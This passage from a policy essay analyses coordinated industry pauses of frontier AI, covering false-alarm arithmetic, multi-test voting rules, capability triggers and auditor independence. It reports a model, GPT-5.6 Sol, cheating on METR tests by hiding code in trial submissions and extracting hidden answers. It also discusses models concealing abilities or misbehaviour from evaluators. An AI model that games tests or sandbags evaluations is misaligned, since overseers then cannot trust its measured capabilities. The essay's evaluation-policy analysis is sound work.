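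Competition law may be the hardest obstacle. In both the United States and the European Union, it can be illegal for rivals to agree to restrict output, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, suggest that each company could separately commit to pausing and hear about failures only through an auditor. This would reduce the legal risk, but four companies might then have to withdraw products without seeing the auditor's evidence.

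A pause could also make later progress more abrupt if researchers spend it improving their methods on small models and then return to large ones. Chinese developers might also use the time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China overblown, partly because the pauses would be too short to matter, but that depends on how often pauses happen.

### How two errors become ten pauses

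Suppose five developers each run ten tests, four times a year, and each test wrongly fails a safe model 1% of the time. That makes 200 tests a year, which would produce two false failures on average. The chance of at least one false failure in any year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Across the five companies, there are two false failures a year. If each one pauses only the company whose model failed, a company is paused needlessly once every two and a half years on average. If each one pauses all five, every company is paused needlessly twice a year, and four-fifths of those pauses are triggered by another company's model. If each pause lasted 18 days, as the June 2026 halt did, every company would lose about 36 days a year instead of seven. Over several years, that would give a rival outside the scheme a real advantage.

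Companies' willingness to obey would also fall faster. With the 5% decay from the ten-year example, after a year of coordinated pauses each company would have about a 90% chance of obeying the next one. If the five companies decide independently, the chance that all of them would obey is about 60%. Alaga and Schuett raise this danger under the heading "wolf cries" and say that the scheme should trigger only in rare cases, but a 1% error rate across 200 tests a year would trigger it too often.

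Coordination multiplies false pauses by less if the companies' errors are linked. If every false failure comes from a fault in the test itself, and all five companies use the same tests, their models fail together. Each of the 0.4 false alarms a year would then have stopped all five companies anyway, so coordination adds no false pauses. A shared auditor would link the companies' errors more closely, but five failures at once would look like overwhelming evidence even when they came from a single mistake.

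A real failure in one model doesn't always justify pausing every developer. Pausing four more companies costs roughly four times as much as pausing one, and it prevents harm only if their models share the danger. They probably do if the dangerous ability comes from scale alone, but if the failure came from one company's training mistake, pausing the others achieves nothing. An auditor would need to judge the cause before extending the pause, and couldn't do so from the test score alone.

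### What a second test buys

The simplest protection against false alarms is to test again. If a second test has the same 1% error rate and its errors are independent of the first, both will wrongly fail a safe model once in 10,000 tries, which cuts false pauses from two a year to one in fifty years. The second test adds little work, because auditors run it only after a first failure, or about twice a year in quiet times.

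But a second test can also wrongly clear a dangerous model. If each test independently misses 10% of real dangers, pausing only when a model fails both raises the misses to 19%, since a miss by either test blocks the pause. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and chemical plants face the same problem. A needless shutdown, which they call a spurious trip, loses production and can be dangerous because restarting a plant is risky. Their usual compromise is to install three sensors and shut the plant down when at least two detect a hazard.

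The table applies these rules to the 200 occasions when the five developers test a model. The missed dangers column assumes that errors are independent.

| Rule for pausing | Real dangers missed | False pauses a year, independent errors | False pauses a year, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test fails | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Either of two fails | 1% | about 4 | about 3 |
| Both of two fail | 19% | 0.02 | about 1 |
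| Two of three fail | 2.8% | 0.06 | about 1 |

If errors are independent, requiring a model to fail two out of three tests reduces the share of dangers missed from 10% to 2.8%, and the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.03%, compared with a single test. Suppose one real danger appears every five years, in one of that year's 200 tests. About 8% of pauses would be for a real danger under the single-test rule, compared with about three-quarters under the two-out-of-three rule. The two-out-of-three rule requires roughly twice as much testing, because auditors have to run a second test even when the model passes the first.

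Shared errors remove most of the benefit of requiring several tests to agree. If half of the false failures would recur in every test, about one false pause a year would remain, however many tests had to agree. If half of the misses were also shared, the two-out-of-three miss rate would rise from 2.8% to about 6%. Plant engineers call this share the beta factor. They usually estimate it at 10% or less, and lower it by buying sensors from different manufacturers or measuring temperature as well as pressure.

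AI tests probably share more of their errors than that. Two teams may write different questions but run them through the same software, or both may fail to draw out a model's full abilities. A better second check would use another kind of evidence, such as records of what the model has done in ordinary use. Nobody has measured the beta factor for dangerous-capability tests. An auditor could start by running several of these tests on models whose abilities are already well known.

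Alternatively, the developer whose model failed could stop at once, and the other four could stop only if a second test confirmed the result, much as missile-warning officers brought in more senior people as the evidence grew. This would cause about 2.1 false firm-pauses a year instead of ten if the two tests' errors were independent, and about six if half the errors were shared. A rival's equally dangerous model could keep running during the second test, so that test should be ready in advance.

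### Choosing a number in advance

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve company policies it reviewed. Only two companies, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on numerical scores. Microsoft argued that its verbal thresholds allow more flexibility while the science of measuring AI risk is still young.

METR also produces the number that people most often suggest as a trigger. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. A model with a two-month horizon might need only an afternoon to finish a task that takes a person two months.

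One proposal from 2026 would halt development once an independent body measures this horizon at more than two months. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. The main purpose is to have a definite commitment in place before the pressure to continue becomes too strong.

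The trigger would fire in the second half of 2027 if the reported growth in AI task horizons continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Reaching two months, or about 350 working hours, would take a little over three more doublings.

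Other triggers measure the speed of progress. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for self-improvement, which a company would reach after progressing at five times its earlier pace for several months. If "several" means six, the company would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier pace before the trigger fired. Anthropic has used a doubling of pace as a trigger, which would fire much sooner but is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

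The difficulty arose in practice in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger set at 2 falls well inside that range. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check her judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

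According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested another measure in November for pacing development, which is how much a model's perplexity improves during pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A developer can calculate it precisely over a huge body of text, without setting the model a task it could cheat on. But companies would have to use the same text and adjust for how their models divide it into pieces. A better score also doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has gained, so perplexity seems more useful for limiting the general pace than for deciding when to stop a particular model.

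A scheme can also have more than one threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line gets extra protection and oversight, while one that crosses a red line may face limits on development or release. If one developer's yellow-line result required every other developer to run extra checks instead of pausing, a false alarm would disrupt their work far less.

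### Acting before anyone is hurt

Some events justify warning other companies or governments before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, name three: a model helps somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its system. A company that notices a theft may never see what the thief does with the model, so it may be unable to give a warning if the rules require proof of harm first.

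Gomez and Machado's threshold is nearly the opposite of the Kill Switch Act's clause on ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But theirs is for alerting other countries and coordinating a response, which is much less disruptive than a halt. A false alert only wastes some officials' time, so weak evidence is enough to act on.

For other incidents, the criteria in their framework are whether AI contributed, how severe the harm is and whether the incident belongs to a larger pattern. The framework also covers near misses if they reveal a weakness that other developers may share. This approach would suit coordinated pausing well. Every developer could be required to search its own systems within a few days of another's near miss, as Anthropic did in July, and to pause only if it found something.

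An event such as a theft of model weights is also less likely than a test score to trigger a false alarm, because companies rarely lose their weights. But the pause would come after the weights were stolen, and pausing the thief's competitors wouldn't undo the theft. "Loss of control" is harder to recognise than a theft, and a loose definition would include the kind of trivial cases that are a problem for the Kill Switch Act.

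### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn what the final tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

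If a coordinated scheme had required all developers to stop once any model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's scoring of the model's cheating would have determined whether they had to stop.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range | 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Does not fire |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
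| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fires |

Two of the three readings would have triggered a pause for every developer. All three come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so they show how much the result depends on one scoring decision. Counting them as votes, as a refinery might with three separate sensors, would be a mistake.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This suits a measure of honest software work, but a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting every cheat as a success probably gives too high an estimate, since copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most near the threshold.

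METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. Later evidence fits that judgement reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra had a week-long horizon in early September. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models of late June would have had a horizon of about 25 hours, so a 40-hour trigger would probably have fired about ten weeks before the best models reached that level. This check is rough because it uses a different model and a newer set of tasks.

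The cheating made an already uncertain measurement worse. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range spans about 13 months of progress. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them. Only five of the 228 tasks would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that David Rein, another METR researcher, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

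A trigger therefore has to specify which part of the range counts. If the upper end has to pass 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.6's result would have triggered an industry-wide halt in early 2026. If the lower end has to pass 40 hours, even GPT-5.6 Sol's 71-hour estimate would not have triggered one, because its range starts at 13 hours. Using the upper end would cause more false alarms but fewer misses than using the lower end.

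### Fixed rules and judgement

A fixed trigger avoids an argument during an emergency. It might have overridden the advice of the OpenAI staff who opposed stopping the evaluation on 27 June. It would also apply equally to all companies, whereas the order against Anthropic apparently did not.

A common rule also weakens the usual excuse for not pausing, which is that rivals won't pause either. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection. If each company reserves that right, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. A shared trigger would prevent this among the companies it covers.

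But if one failed test pauses every developer, companies have a reason to manipulate the results. They can train a model to do well on the safety tests without removing the danger. They may also want a model to fail. Alaga and Schuett worry that the leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or that a company lagging behind could do so to catch up. In a group of five companies, the one that triggered the pause would stop itself and four rivals.

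The remedies for these two abuses conflict, because keeping the questions and some of the methods secret makes it harder to train a model to pass, while publishing the methods makes it harder to fake a failure. A shared auditor could publish the questions after each round, though it would then need new ones for the next. It would also have to check that the model on sale is the one it tested, since a model can change after testing, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did between the outside tests and its release.

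A model may distort its own test results. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the test environment. A model that hid its abilities in one test might hide them in all three, which would defeat a two-out-of-three vote. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Fixed triggers handle this poorly, since they count any clean result as a pass.

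The measure can also change after companies have agreed to it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements, which use longer and more open-ended tasks. A two-month trigger would mean something different on each version of the task list. Models still did poorly where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

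Results from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of that length are less than a tenth of the working week that METR's newer tasks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers and so greatly overstate what models can do in practice. If the aim is to stop before AI automates research, OpenAI's figure may be more relevant. But OpenAI chooses the tasks and does the measuring, so the figure would be a poor trigger for a halt that OpenAI might want to avoid.

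A halt procedure can combine rules and judgement by fixing the steps in advance and leaving part of the decision open. Before testing a model, an auditor could publish how it will score cheating, which end of the range counts and who will run the second test. A result over the threshold would stop that developer at once, and a panel would have a week to decide whether other developers' models shared the danger. If the panel missed its deadline, the other developers would stop too. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts also makes a pause the default.

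Such an auditor would need more independence than METR had in June, because it can't depend on one company's permission to announce a finding that could stop all five. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.
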